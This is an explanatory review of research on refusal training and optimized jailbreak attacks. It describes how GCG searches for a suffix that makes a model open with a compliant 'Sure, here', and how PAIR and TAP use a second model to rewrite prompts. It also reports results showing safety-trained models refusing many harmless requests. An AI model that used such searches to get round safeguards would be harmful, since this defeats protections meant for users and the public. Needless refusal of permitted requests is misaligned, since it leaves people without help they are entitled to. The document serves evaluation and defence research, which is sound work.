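# Why more refusal training can leave models less robust to optimized attacks

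## What are refusal training and optimized attacks?

Refusal training is fine-tuning that makes a language model more likely to decline harmful requests. Developers take a model that can already follow instructions, give it requests for help with crimes, weapons or abuse, and adjust its parameters until it is likely to refuse. In an optimized attack, a search program adjusts a prompt until a given model complies with a request that it would otherwise decline. More refusal training does not necessarily make this search harder, because a model can refuse almost every harmful request in its plain form and still be easily made to comply by an input that a search has found.

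In *HarmBench* (2024), Mazeika, Phan and colleagues ran 18 attack methods against 33 models and recorded the attack success rate (ASR), the fraction of harmful requests for which a model gives a harmful answer. Llama 2 7B Chat, which Meta released in 2023 after several rounds of safety training, had an ASR of 0.8% on plain requests. Its ASR was 32.5% under Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), the search method that Zou, Wang and colleagues presented in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023). R2D2, a model that Mazeika and colleagues made themselves, had a higher ASR on plain requests than under GCG. PAIR and TAP, in the last two rows below, use a second language model to keep rewriting the prompt.

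| Attack | ASR, Llama 2 7B Chat | ASR, R2D2 |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain request) | 0.8% | 14.2% |
| GCG | 32.5% | 5.5% |
| PAIR | 9.3% | 48.0% |
| TAP | 9.3% | 60.8% |

The ranking on plain requests therefore does not predict the ranking under GCG. The comparison is limited, though, because the two models start from different base models and Mazeika and colleagues trained R2D2 on prompts that GCG kept updating. *CHASE* (2026), a study of adversarial training, lists R2D2 among the defences trained and tested on the same family of attacks. R2D2 does far worse than Llama 2 against PAIR and TAP. Its 14.2% ASR on plain requests also comes mostly from requests with a supporting document, where its ASR is 48%, compared with 1% on short, self-contained requests.

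A cleaner test measures the same model before and after refusal training. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) did this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*. Refusal training cut the attack success rate from 8.6% to zero on plain requests and from 19.7% to 3.9% under GCG, but raised it from 8.9% to 14.3% under PAIR. That rise is small, and Sheshadri and colleagues warn that in some cases most of the answers their automatic grader marked as harmful may have been false alarms. This result is a reason to examine the effect on each attack separately, but it does not establish that refusal training weakens models in general.

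### How refusal training works

The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning. Each training example pairs a harmful request x with a refusal r, and training lowers −log π(r | x), where π(r | x) is the probability the model assigns to the refusal. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) took 2,000 questions that people had written to provoke an earlier model and had GPT-3.5-turbo write safe replies, most of them refusals. *Characterizing Model-Native Skills* (2026) describes a simpler method that pairs each harmful query with one of 20 stock refusals, drawn at random so that the model does not overfit to a single phrase.

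Preference training uses pairs of answers instead. For a harmful request, the preferred answer is a refusal r and the dispreferred one is a harmful answer h. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers first fit a reward model to many such comparisons. They then train the language model to earn a high reward, with a penalty for drifting far from a reference model, usually a copy of the model as it stood before this stage. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that a single loss can replace both steps. For one pair it is

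L_DPO = −log σ( β · ( log π(r | x)/π_ref(r | x) − log π(h | x)/π_ref(h | x) ) )

Here π_ref is the reference model, σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the loss keeps the model close to the reference. The loss falls as the model raises the probability of the refusal relative to that of the harmful answer, with both measured against the reference model.

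The training method can matter as much as the amount of data. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared supervised fine-tuning, fine-tuning on written reasoning about safety, and a preference method called ORPO on three open models, and found that the method changed how refusal works inside the model. Results from one kind of refusal training may therefore not apply to another.

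Whatever the method, developers rarely train on harmful requests alone, since a model that saw nothing but refusals would soon refuse everything. They mix in ordinary requests with helpful answers. The training loss then has two parts:

L = (1 − w) · L_help + w · L_safe

L_help is the average loss on the ordinary examples, L_safe is the average loss on the safety examples, and w, between 0 and 1, is the safety weight. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2025) used a loss of this form with w = 0.2.

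Many studies never write down a w. They pour both kinds of example into one pool and average over it, which sets w implicitly. With n_s safety examples, n_h ordinary ones, and a multiplier m on the loss of each safety example,

w = m · n_s / (m · n_s + n_h)

Bianchi and colleagues' largest mixture had 2,000 safety examples and 20,000 ordinary ones, with no multiplier, so w was about 0.09. Matching Qi and colleagues' w of 0.2 with the same data would require a multiplier of 2.5 on each safety example.

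### Four meanings of "more"

"More refusal training" can mean more safety examples, a larger share of safety examples in the mixture, a larger weight w, or more training steps. Experiments often change several of these at once. Bianchi and colleagues added between 100 and 2,000 safety examples to a fixed 20,000 ordinary ones, which raised the share of safety examples from 0.5% to 9%. Because they trained for up to four passes over the data, the maximum number of steps also rose, from about 630 to about 690. They found that a share of around 3% made the model much safer, and that too many safety examples led it to refuse safe prompts. Because the count and the share rose together, we can't tell from this experiment which was responsible.

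Training on a harmful request with an unfamiliar topic or style can extend refusal to cases that the old data missed, while one more variation on a well-covered theme adds little. To isolate this effect, an experimenter has to hold the share of harmful examples constant. *Characterizing Model-Native Skills* uses two harmless examples for every harmful one in all its training sets, so that differences in robustness reflect which attack prompts went into training.

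If the share of safety examples grows because there are fewer ordinary ones, the model is trained on fewer harmless requests that it should answer, including those that look dangerous. The most likely downside is that it will refuse more requests needlessly.

Raising w increases each safety example's effect on the parameters without changing the data. In theory, this is equivalent to copying the safety examples several times. Unlike adding new examples, it makes the model fit the same requests more closely and teaches it nothing about others.

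How much w matters may also depend on how long training lasts. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, weighted some examples more than others across a range of networks and tasks. The weights had a clear effect early in training, but after enough passes over the data, the result for most ratios between 256:1 and 1:256 was indistinguishable from training without weights. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, gave a theoretical explanation for this fading, which occurs when a network can separate its training data perfectly. Intuitively, once the loss on every example is close to zero, multiplying it by a larger number changes little. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), a replication on toy data and small images, found the same fading.

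None of these three studies looked at refusal, so extending their results from classifiers to chat models is an inference. Fine-tuning runs are often short, so w may still have much of its early effect when they stop. Two experiments with the same w could therefore give different results just because one ran longer. Byrd and Lipton found that one common form of regularization, meaning penalties that keep a network's parameters small, restored part of the weights' influence.

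Finally, extra training steps make the model fit more closely to the examples it already has, without adding data or emphasis. The model can then also fit accidental features of those examples.

### Attacks as a search

A jailbreak is an attack that gets a model to break its own safety rules. *SoK*, a survey of the field by Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), defines it as transforming a harmful prompt that the model would refuse into a different prompt. The attack succeeds if the model's answer fulfils the original intent. People can write such prompts by hand, but in an optimized attack, a program searches for them using feedback from the target model. A white-box attacker can read the model's parameters and gradients, while a black-box attacker, such as one using PAIR or TAP, needs only its replies.

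GCG is the standard white-box example. It leaves the harmful request x as it is and looks for a string of extra text s, a suffix, that solves

minimize over s: −log p(t | x, s)

where t is the opening of a compliant answer and p is the probability that the model assigns to it. Minimizing the negative logarithm is the same as maximizing the probability. The target is only an opening because a harmful request has many possible answers, and Zou and colleagues found that a model which begins by agreeing usually carries on. They optimized a single suffix on 25 requests to Llama 2 7B Chat, then added it to 100 requests that had played no part in the search. It worked on 84 of them.

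### Average loss and worst-case loss

Refusal training and optimized attacks are concerned with different quantities. Write ℓ(x) for the loss on a prompt x, for instance the negative log probability of a refusal. Refusal training lowers

average loss = mean of ℓ(x) over the training prompts

An attacker is free to replace x with any prompt x′ from a set N(x), such as x followed by any short suffix. What counts under attack is therefore

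worst-case loss = mean, over the same prompts, of the largest ℓ(x′) for x′ in N(x)

Since N(x) includes x itself, the worst-case loss is at least as large as the average loss, so a low worst-case loss guarantees a low average. The reverse does not hold, because a training set can cover only a tiny fraction of the possible versions of each request. A suffix of ten tokens (the word fragments that a model reads), drawn from a vocabulary of 32,000, allows about 10⁴⁵ versions.

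Suppose, for example, that a model refuses plain harmful requests with probability 0.90 and the worst version of each with probability 0.50. Further training raises the refusal probability on plain requests to 0.999, but it also changes the model's behaviour elsewhere, and the probability on the worst versions drops to 0.30. The average loss falls from 0.105 to 0.001, while the worst-case loss rises from 0.69 to 1.20. The training loss doesn't measure this increase because the training prompts don't include the inputs where refusal weakened. The worst case could equally well have improved, as it did under GCG in Sheshadri and colleagues' experiments. Ordinary refusal training doesn't determine which of these happens, whereas adversarial training targets the worst case directly by training on inputs or internal states perturbed to make the current model fail.

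Qi and colleagues describe one way the two losses diverge in practice. The probability of a harmful answer is the probability of its first token times the probability of the rest given that token. Training can push this product towards zero by lowering only the first factor. Llama 2 7B Chat fits this description fairly well. It opened 96.1% of its replies to harmful instructions with one of two stock phrases. When Qi and colleagues supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer and let the model continue, the ASR was 42%; with forty tokens it reached 57%. GCG targets this weakness by maximizing the probability of a compliant opening.

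### Measuring attacks and refusals

To compute an attack success rate (ASR), researchers give the model a set of attack prompts and have a grader mark each answer 1 if it is harmful and 0 if it is not. The ASR is the mean of these marks. Some papers use "ASR" only for attack prompts and "harmfulness rate" for plain requests. This report uses ASR for both.

The attack success rate (ASR) depends heavily on the set-up. For Llama 2 7B Chat under GCG, Sheshadri and colleagues report 16.8% and Mazeika and colleagues 32.5%, while Qi and colleagues report 36.5% on one set of requests and 65.6% on another. These studies differ in their requests, their graders and how they ran the search. Mazeika and colleagues also found that the length of the answer could change the ASR by up to 30% under the cruder graders of earlier work. Comparisons within one study are therefore safer than comparisons across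 several. The ASR also depends on whether the prompts come from a fixed attack set, which is reused against every model, or from an adaptive attack, which is run afresh against each. Xu and colleagues object to relying on the ASR alone, since two attacks with the same score can differ in how reliably they work and which weakness they exploit.

A model that refuses everything has an ASR of zero, so researchers also measure over-refusal, the share of harmless requests that a model declines. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) includes safe questions, such as how to kill weeds in a garden, that share vocabulary with dangerous ones. The 70B version of Llama 2 Chat, with its original system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation), fully refused 38% of these safe questions and partly refused another 22%. Without the system prompt, the figures fell to 14% and 16%,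 so not all over-refusal comes from training.

Four benchmarks recur in the studies of refusal training, two for harmful requests and two mainly for harmless ones.

| Benchmark | Contents |
|---|---|
| HarmBench | 510 harmful behaviours, 400 in text and 110 with images, plus a standard grader |
| AdvBench | 500 harmful strings and 500 harmful instructions, from Zou and colleagues; only 58 distinct behaviours by Mazeika and colleagues' count |
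| XSTest | 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast |
| OR-Bench | 80,000 safe prompts that models may refuse, about 1,000 of them especially hard, and 600 toxic prompts |

Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) built *OR-Bench* partly because XSTest had become too easy: Llama-3-70b answered nearly all of its safe prompts properly. Across 32 models, they found a rank correlation of 0.89 between refusing toxic prompts and refusing safe ones. Newer models tended to over-refuse less than their predecessors, so the link is not fixed. The study also compared finished models from different developers, so it does not show how increasing the safety weight would affect a single model.

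## How can one tell whether more refusal training changed robustness?

To learn whether more refusal training changed a model's robustness, researchers can train two versions that differ only in that training, attack both, and compare their attack success rates (ASRs). Such comparisons often mislead, because the choice of attack prompts, the effort spent searching for attacks and the grading of answers can all produce differences unrelated to robustness. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many conclusions about which system is safer rest on ASRs that measure different things, or that measure the intended thing badly. A model that refuses everything also gets a low ASR.

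### Fixed and adaptive attacks

The simplest test uses a fixed set of attacks. Suppose researchers search for prompts that break the original model, keep the ones that work, give the model more refusal training, and try the same prompts again. Because they kept only successful prompts, the attack success rate (ASR) starts near 100% and can hardly rise. It will probably fall after any training that shifts the model's behaviour, even if a new search would break the retrained model just as easily.

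*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) showed how large this error can be. It tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections (instructions that an attacker hides in text the model has to process) using adaptive attacks. Developers had reported ASRs near zero for most of these defences, but the adaptive attacks exceeded 90% against most of the 12. The ASR against MetaSecAlign, a model fine-tuned to resist prompt injections, rose from 2% on a fixed benchmark to 96% under adaptive attack. Against Circuit Breakers, which trains a model to produce incoherent text in place of harmful answers, it reached 100% on HarmBench. Nasr and colleagues checked the attacks by hand, so grading errors don't explain the gap.

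Even an adaptive search gives only a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve. On a subset of cases, Nasr and colleagues' automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while a large group of human attackers collectively succeeded every time.

These results don't show whether the defences helped at all. Nasr and colleagues tested whether they could break each defence given plenty of computing power, but did not measure how much extra effort each one required. Refusal training would be useful if it made a model ten times slower to break, but a long enough search would still bring the attack success rate near 100% with or without it.

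### Search budgets and settings

To detect a difference in the effort needed to break each version, researchers need the ASR at several search budgets, because both versions can look safe at a small budget and both can fail at a large one. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, recommend holding either the budget or the success rate fixed when comparing attacks. These measurements take a lot of compute: by their count, GCG with its default settings needs 256,000 forward passes (single runs) of the target model for each harmful request. PAIR needs up to 60,000, split between the target and the attacking model.

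Small choices in the set-up also affect the ASR. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with several reasonable variations in prompt format, numerical precision and the rules for allowed tokens. The ASR ranged from 71% to 85%, but dropped to 47% when they left out the system prompt. Against Llama 2 7B Chat, an implementation that mishandled a single whitespace token reached 63% after 250 steps, compared with 91% for the correct one. If researchers retrain a model and change its prompt format at the same time, the format alone could produce a change in ASR that looks like an effect of the retraining.

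GCG also has a subtler bias, because it usually aims for a reply that begins with "Sure, here", whichever model it attacks. In a small test with one harmless request, Beyer and colleagues found that several models with extra safety training gave this kind of opening a very low probability. They suspect the safety training data contained similar openings. More refusal training could therefore defeat the standard search by suppressing one phrase, while leaving other ways of complying easy to reach.

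Most benchmarks are also too small to reveal modest changes. Beyer and colleagues calculate that if an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 requests, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from 41.7% to 58.3%. Sheshadri and colleagues found a 5-point rise under PAIR. An experimenter would need roughly 550 requests per model, more than HarmBench contains, to have an 80% chance of detecting a change that small at the usual 5% significance level, assuming a separate sample for each model. Giving both models the same requests and comparing the results one by one makes small changes easier to detect, because some of the random variation cancels out.

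### Errors in grading

A simple automatic judge searches each answer for refusal phrases and counts the answer as harmful if it finds none. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) has examples of this method misjudging answers that contain neither a refusal phrase nor harmful content, and answers that begin with a refusal and then give harmful content.

*The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) compared two judges with human labels on 100 answers. The refusal-phrase judge wrongly flagged 53.2% of harmless answers, while a judge based on GPT-4 wrongly flagged 4.8%. Each missed 13.2% of the harmful answers. Refusal-phrase judges are still in use. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) used a list of 30 phrases for its main measure and also used a language-model judge.

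The effect on a comparison is easy to calculate. If a judge catches a fraction t of harmful answers and wrongly flags a fraction f of harmless ones, and the true ASR is a, then

measured ASR = t · a + f · (1 − a)

For the refusal-phrase judge, t is 0.868 and f is 0.532. If the true ASR falls from 30% to 10%, the ASR measured by this judge falls only from 63% to 57%. With the GPT-4 judge, it would fall from 29% to 13%. As long as t and f are the same for both models, and t is larger than f, the judge's errors shrink the difference but can't reverse it.

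Refusal training can change f. Suppose a model learns to change the subject without a stock apology, so that f rises from 5% to 15%, while the true ASR falls from 10% to 8%. With t still at 0.868, the measured ASR rises from 13% to 21%. Researchers would wrongly conclude that the training had made the model less robust.

Judges' errors do vary in this way. Beyer and colleagues graded about 5.3 million answers with two popular judges and found discrepancies of up to 25% for particular attacks and up to 24% across models. They also reanalysed a published comparison of OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. o1 was significantly more robust by the automatic grades (p = 0.004), but by human grades the two models resisted 92% and 90% of the attacks, a difference well within chance (p = 0.38).

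False positives also build up over repeated attempts. If a judge wrongly flags 4.8% of harmless answers, and its errors are independent, then 20 attempts at one request will produce at least one false success 63% of the time. More attempts can therefore raise the measured ASR of a model that never complies. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) used more than 6,000 human labels to correct for this. Best-of-N, an attack that samples many variations of a request, had the highest ASR in one comparison before the correction and the lowest after it.

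The judges in that study did barely better than chance. But the researchers labelled only answers that another judge had already flagged as harmful, which removed most of the easy cases. A combination of three automatic evaluators in *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) agreed with human labels on 89% of 600 answers.

For a comparison, a judge's average accuracy matters less than whether its errors change with the factor under study. *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (2026), a study of attacks that use images, checked this directly by having an annotator label 250 answers from four experimental conditions. Replacing the judge's grades with the annotator's moved the estimated attack success rate by at most 7.2 percentage points and reversed none of the main rankings. Researchers could run the same check at each level of refusal training.

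### Models that refuse too much

Robustness training can also make a model refuse harmless requests. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024) tested models on 5,700 harmless exam questions from MMLU, a standard test of knowledge. Zephyr-7B refused none of them, a version with adversarial training refused 217, and a version trained with the R2D2 method refused 308. These are only 4% and 5% of the questions, but the questions weren't designed to look dangerous. Such models may have a low attack success rate (ASR) partly because they decline anything unusual. Beyer and colleagues recommend that developers of defences always report over-refusal next to the ASR, and point out that measuring it takes little compute because each question needs one answer and no search for an attack.

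### The adversarial trigger study

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2025), in *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, give a clear example of models that refuse plain requests but comply when a search finds the right suffix. They used GCG to find these suffixes, which they call triggers, for models with either supervised or preference-based safety training. For each model, they ran three searches on the same 25 harmful requests and measured how much the suffix raised the ASR over plain requests. The plain-request figures below come from an earlier version of the study, *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (2024), and are averages over five sets of requests.

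| Model | Safety training | ASR on plain requests | Rise in ASR after 100 search steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Preference | 0.0% | 0 points |
| Starling-7B-β | Preference | 1.0% | 0 points |
| DistilLlama2-7B | Supervised | 0.2% | 40 points or more |
| Saferpaca-7B | Supervised | 2.1% | 40 points or more |
| SelfAlign-7B | Supervised | 4.8% | 40 points or more |
| Vicuna-7B | Supervised | 12.0% | 40 points or more |

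DistilLlama2-7B is the most informative case. Meade and colleagues made it by training the Llama 2 7B base model on answers from Llama 2 7B Chat. It learned to refuse plain requests almost as reliably as the chat model but did not acquire the chat model's resistance to the search. They also trained Saferpaca-7B from the same base model on Bianchi and colleagues' largest mixture, but they did not test the smaller mixtures, so we can't tell whether the additional safety examples made the model easier or harder to attack.

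We can't credit the difference to preference training alone, because the two groups also differ in their data, and some of the preference-trained models had gone through extensive testing by human attackers. In the study's only controlled comparison, Meade and colleagues trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on one dataset, once with supervised fine-tuning and once with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). The two versions were about equally vulnerable, though Meade and colleagues suspect that the model was too small, or had too little data, for DPO to work well.

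The study also shows how search budgets and fixed attack sets can mislead. Llama 2 7B Chat looked immune after 100 steps. But when Meade and colleagues repeated part of Zou and colleagues' original experiment with 500 steps, its ASR averaged 50%, with a standard deviation of 30 points across three searches. That replication used different requests and a refusal-phrase judge, so false positives may account for some of the increase. With so much variation between searches, a single search is not enough. Against Llama 2 13B Chat, ASR rose by only 4 points on average, and two of the three searches had produced no harmful answers after 24 hours. Suffixes made for either chat model did not work reliably on the other, so a fixed set made on one model is a poor test of even a closely related one.

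### An experiment that would isolate the safety weight

The trigger study compares finished models. To isolate the effect of the safety weight w in the loss, researchers would train copies of one base model that differ only in w, using values of, say, 0, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8. Every copy would see the same safety and ordinary examples, in the same proportions and for the same number of steps.

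One difficulty is that raising w also lowers the weight on ordinary examples. Dividing the loss by (1 − w) makes this clear:

L_help + λ · L_safe, where λ = w / (1 − w)

Going from w = 0.2 to w = 0.8 raises λ from 0.25 to 4, so the safety examples count 16 times as much relative to the ordinary ones. If robustness fell, the cause might be the lower relative weight on ordinary examples rather than the refusal training. To separate the two explanations, the researchers would repeat the runs at the same weights, replacing the safety examples with a second set of harmless requests and helpful answers. They should also repeat the sweep at two or more training lengths, since Byrd and Lipton found that the influence of such weights can fade as training continues.

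Each setting needs several training runs with different random seeds. As its title suggests, *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) gives reason to expect differences even between models trained the same way. The attack search also involves randomness, so each model needs several searches.

The attacks should be adaptive, with a new search against each model, and should include at least one white-box and one black-box method. For GCG, the target opening should also suit the model under attack. Measuring ASR at 100, 500 and 2,500 steps would show how quickly the attacks succeed against each model and how often they succeed by the end. A fixed attack set is also worth running, because the gap between its results and those of the adaptive attacks shows how much apparent robustness comes from using prompts that weren't optimized against the model being tested.

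Researchers could grade answers with two automatic judges and have people label about 100 answers at each weight without knowing which model wrote them. The sample should include answers that the judges called harmless. *XSTest* or *OR-Bench* would measure over-refusal, and ordinary tests of knowledge and instruction-following would measure usefulness.

This experiment would take a lot of compute. Six weights with five seeds each make 30 models. Running one GCG search per request at default settings on every model, over HarmBench's 400 text requests, would take about 3 billion forward passes, before any repeats or controls. Using a small model and a single suffix shared across many requests would reduce this, but the result might not carry over to larger models.

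### What would count for and against the claim

If too much refusal training makes a model less robust, then as w increases, the ASR on plain requests should fall or stay low, while the ASR under adaptive attack should reach a minimum and then rise. The rise should appear across seeds and in the human labels, but not in the control runs. It would be more convincing if it appeared under more than one kind of attack and while the model was still useful. If the model at w = 0.8 can no longer follow ordinary instructions, general damage is a more likely explanation than anything specific to refusal.

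The evidence would count against the claim if the success rate of adaptive attacks kept falling, or levelled off, up to the highest refusal-training weight. A plateau would mean that the extra weight didn't help, but not that it did harm. The confidence intervals would have to be narrow enough to rule out a meaningful rise, for example 5 points. A non-significant difference on 100 requests would not rule one out.

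Some results would support only a narrower claim. If the heavily weighted models break sooner but reach the same ASR after a long search, the training has reduced the search that attacks need without making more of them possible. If the ASR rises under PAIR and falls under GCG, as in Sheshadri and colleagues' experiment, whether the training improved robustness depends on which attacks a developer expects to face. If the ASR falls while over-refusal climbs, the heavier weight may only have made the models more cautious. To test this, the researchers should check whether another method, such as a stricter system prompt, gives the same ASR at the same rate of over-refusal.

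## Does adding refusal data make models easier to attack?

In most published experiments, adding refusal data makes models harder to attack, though the gains shrink as more is added, and the models also start to refuse harmless requests. Nearly all of these experiments use fixed attack prompts, so they are weak evidence about optimized attacks. Some add safety examples to a fixed set of ordinary ones, while others keep the training set the same size and change the share of safety examples.

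### How quickly the gains level off

Bianchi and colleagues used at most 2,000 safety examples in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023). Jiang, Rao and colleagues used up to 60,000 in *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024). They used language models to write WildJailbreak, a set of 262,000 training examples containing direct harmful requests, jailbreak versions of those requests, and harmless prompts that resemble each of the two. They then fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, a base model with no safety training, on 150,000 general examples plus between 2,000 and 60,000 from WildJailbreak, so safety data made up 1.3% to 29% of the total.

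Even 2,000 training examples made the model much safer, but getting above 95% on a combined score took far more, up to 60,000. The score averages the fraction of harmful prompts the model resists and the fraction of harmless prompts it answers, so a model can't do well by refusing everything. Jiang and colleagues used a fixed set of test prompts and did not search for new attacks on each model.

Models that already refuse most harmful requests seem to need less additional refusal data. In *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs*, Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues (2025) started from four finished chat models, two from Meta's Llama 3.1 family and two from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family. They combined 2,949 dangerous requests with various jailbreak templates to make a dataset called Egida. For each model, they selected the training prompts that drew an unsafe answer and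 used Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) to make the model prefer a safe one. They tested the models on topics and templates held out of training.

The attack success rate (ASR) fell by 10–30%, depending on the model. Three of the four models made most of their gains in the first 2,000 samples, while Qwen-2.5-7B improved roughly in proportion to the amount of data throughout its training set. The training sets held 2,153 to 6,410 unsafe answers, so the experiment covers a fairly narrow range. The automatic judge agreed with human raters about 78% of the time, which is accurate enough to detect a large drop but not to tell whether a curve is flat or still falling slightly.

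A more recent result supports the same conclusion. In *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied models in which a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, called experts. Their method, RASA, trains the experts that successful jailbreaks activate unusually often. They report that 25–50% of the available attack samples were enough for it to work well.

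The content of the extra data may matter more than the amount. When Liang and colleagues trained OLMoE, a small open model, on a single jailbreak method, it learned to resist that method almost perfectly but often stayed vulnerable to others. After training on a jailbreak called DeepInception, the attack success rate (ASR) rose from 53% to 62% under FlipAttack and from 76% to 84% under Persuasion, though with 100 test requests per method, chance could easily produce rises of this size. In other combinations, training on one method lowered the ASR of another. For example, training on Persuasion cut the ASR of DeepInception from 90% to 42%. A model trained on all three methods had an ASR of 2% or less under each.

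Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues tested variety more directly by training on one to twelve attack styles and one to six topics. More variety helped in some cases, but the number of samples had a stronger effect. The two results are compatible if Egida's templates are more alike than Liang and colleagues' three methods, but neither group tested this.

### Does too much safety data make a model less safe?

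In *Equilibrate RLHF*, Tan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) come closest to claiming that adding refusal data makes models easier to attack. They argue that simply adding safety data makes a model "over safe" rather than "truly safe", and report that its ability to handle risky prompts fluctuates as the amount of safety data increases. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2-7B-Instruct with DPO on about 260,000 general examples and varying amounts of safety data, then measured the fraction of answers to risky prompts that GPT-4 judged harmless.

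The results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct are below. BeaverTails is a public safety benchmark, the WildChat prompts come from real conversations with chatbots, and Bal-Safe contains 10,000 hard examples from the researchers' own search app. Helpfulness is the average score on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and coding.

| Training | BeaverTails | WildChat | Bal-Safe | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
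| Original model | 0.954 | 0.806 | 0.538 | 0.673 |
| DPO, 20,000 safety examples | 0.972 | 0.903 | 0.709 | 0.673 |
| DPO, 60,000 safety examples | 0.993 | 0.952 | 0.776 | 0.598 |
| Changed loss, 14,000 curated examples | 0.982 | 0.935 | 0.902 | 0.679 |

All three safety scores rise between 20,000 and 60,000 examples, and Qwen2-7B-Instruct follows the same pattern, so this part of the evidence shows no loss of safety from adding examples. Returns did diminish on Bal-Safe, where the first 20,000 examples reduced the rate of harmful answers by 17 percentage points and the next 40,000 reduced it by fewer than 7. They did not diminish on BeaverTails, where going from 20,000 to 60,000 examples cut the rate from 2.8% to 0.7%.

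The fluctuations appear when Tan and colleagues plot scores for Qwen2-7B-Instruct across a wider range of dataset sizes. Each point is a separately trained model, so some scatter is expected even if the underlying trend is flat or rising. The pattern also depends on the type of prompt. The score rose and then levelled off for prompts with harmful intent but no explicitly harmful content, while it kept rising for prompts with explicitly harmful content, such as slurs or the names of banned drugs. Tan and colleagues think the score on these explicit prompts depends on whether the model has learned that a term is dangerous, which takes many examples.

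Their definition of safety also covers more than resistance to misuse. In one of their examples, the safe reply to a question about a politically sensitive event is to refuse. So a higher score can mean that the model has learned more of a content policy, including refusals that other researchers would count as over-refusal.

The effect on helpfulness is clearer. Helpfulness did not change with 20,000 safety examples but fell by about 11% with 60,000, and Qwen2-7B-Instruct had a similar drop. On a set of hard reasoning tasks, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score fell from 0.941 to 0.708. None of these tests was designed to measure over-refusal, so the scores don't show whether the model declined harmless questions or got worse at answering them.

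A large share of safety data does not always have this effect. In Jiang and colleagues' largest mixture, 40% of the examples (200,000 of 500,000) came from WildJailbreak. Compared with training on the general data alone, the score on one test of conversation rose from 5.84 to 6.29, and the win rate on a test of instruction-following fell from 75.9% to 74.6%. Half of the WildJailbreak examples were harmless prompts with helpful answers, which may explain the difference. Jiang and colleagues also used a different training method, supervised fine-tuning. DPO can lower the probability of the refusals it is meant to favour, so the number of preference pairs is an imperfect measure of how much refusal a model has learned.

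The 14,000-example run in the last row of the table was safer than the 60,000-example run because of two other changes Tan and colleagues made, not because it used less data. They chose the mix of prompt types deliberately, and they altered the loss to focus on the parts of each answer that make it safe or unsafe. A separate comparison on Qwen2-7B-Instruct shows how much each change contributed. On real-world prompts, ordinary DPO scored 0.699 with 20,000 uncurated examples, 0.753 with the 14,000 curated ones and 0.766 with 60,000 uncurated ones. With the curated data, changing the loss raised the score to 0.902. Curation therefore nearly made up for a fourfold difference in quantity, and most of the remaining gain came from the new loss.

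Tan and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not test more sophisticated red-teaming methods (ways of attacking a system to find its weaknesses), so we can't tell from their results whether the model with 60,000 safety examples was easier or harder to break with an optimized attack.

### Raising the share of refusals

The effect of the refusal share is easier to isolate when the total amount of training is constant. Park, Park and Kang (2025) kept it constant in *ASGUARD* while testing defences against a simple attack that rewords harmful requests in the past tense. They fine-tuned four chat models on mixtures of 5% or 30% refusals of such requests, with ordinary conversations making up the rest. The training set had 1,000 examples for the Llama and Qwen models and 5,000 for Gemma and OLMo. The table shows ASR under the past-tense attack and over-refusal on the hard subset of OR-Bench.

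| Model | ASR, original | ASR, 5% refusals | ASR, 30% refusals | Over-refusal, original | Over-refusal, 5% | Over-refusal, 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42% | 21% | 3% | 28.9% | 50.8% | 80.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51% | 47% | 0% | 12.9% | 38.8% | 98.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 38% | 0% | 0% | 70.5% | 89.0% | 94.9% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 28% | 21% | 8% | 43.5% | 57.9% | 91.8% |

The larger share of refusal data lowered ASR on three of the four models (Gemma's was already zero) and raised over-refusal on all four. At 30%, the Qwen model refused nearly every harmless prompt in the test, so its ASR of zero doesn't show that it could recognize harm.

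Two features of the design limit what we can conclude. First, the training and test prompts were both past-tense versions of requests from the same benchmark, so the tuned models may have been trained on requests very similar to the test ones. Second, the training set stayed the same size, so raising the share of refusals from 5% to 30% (from 50 to 300 refusals for the Llama and Qwen models) also meant removing ordinary conversations. Either change could have caused the over-refusal.

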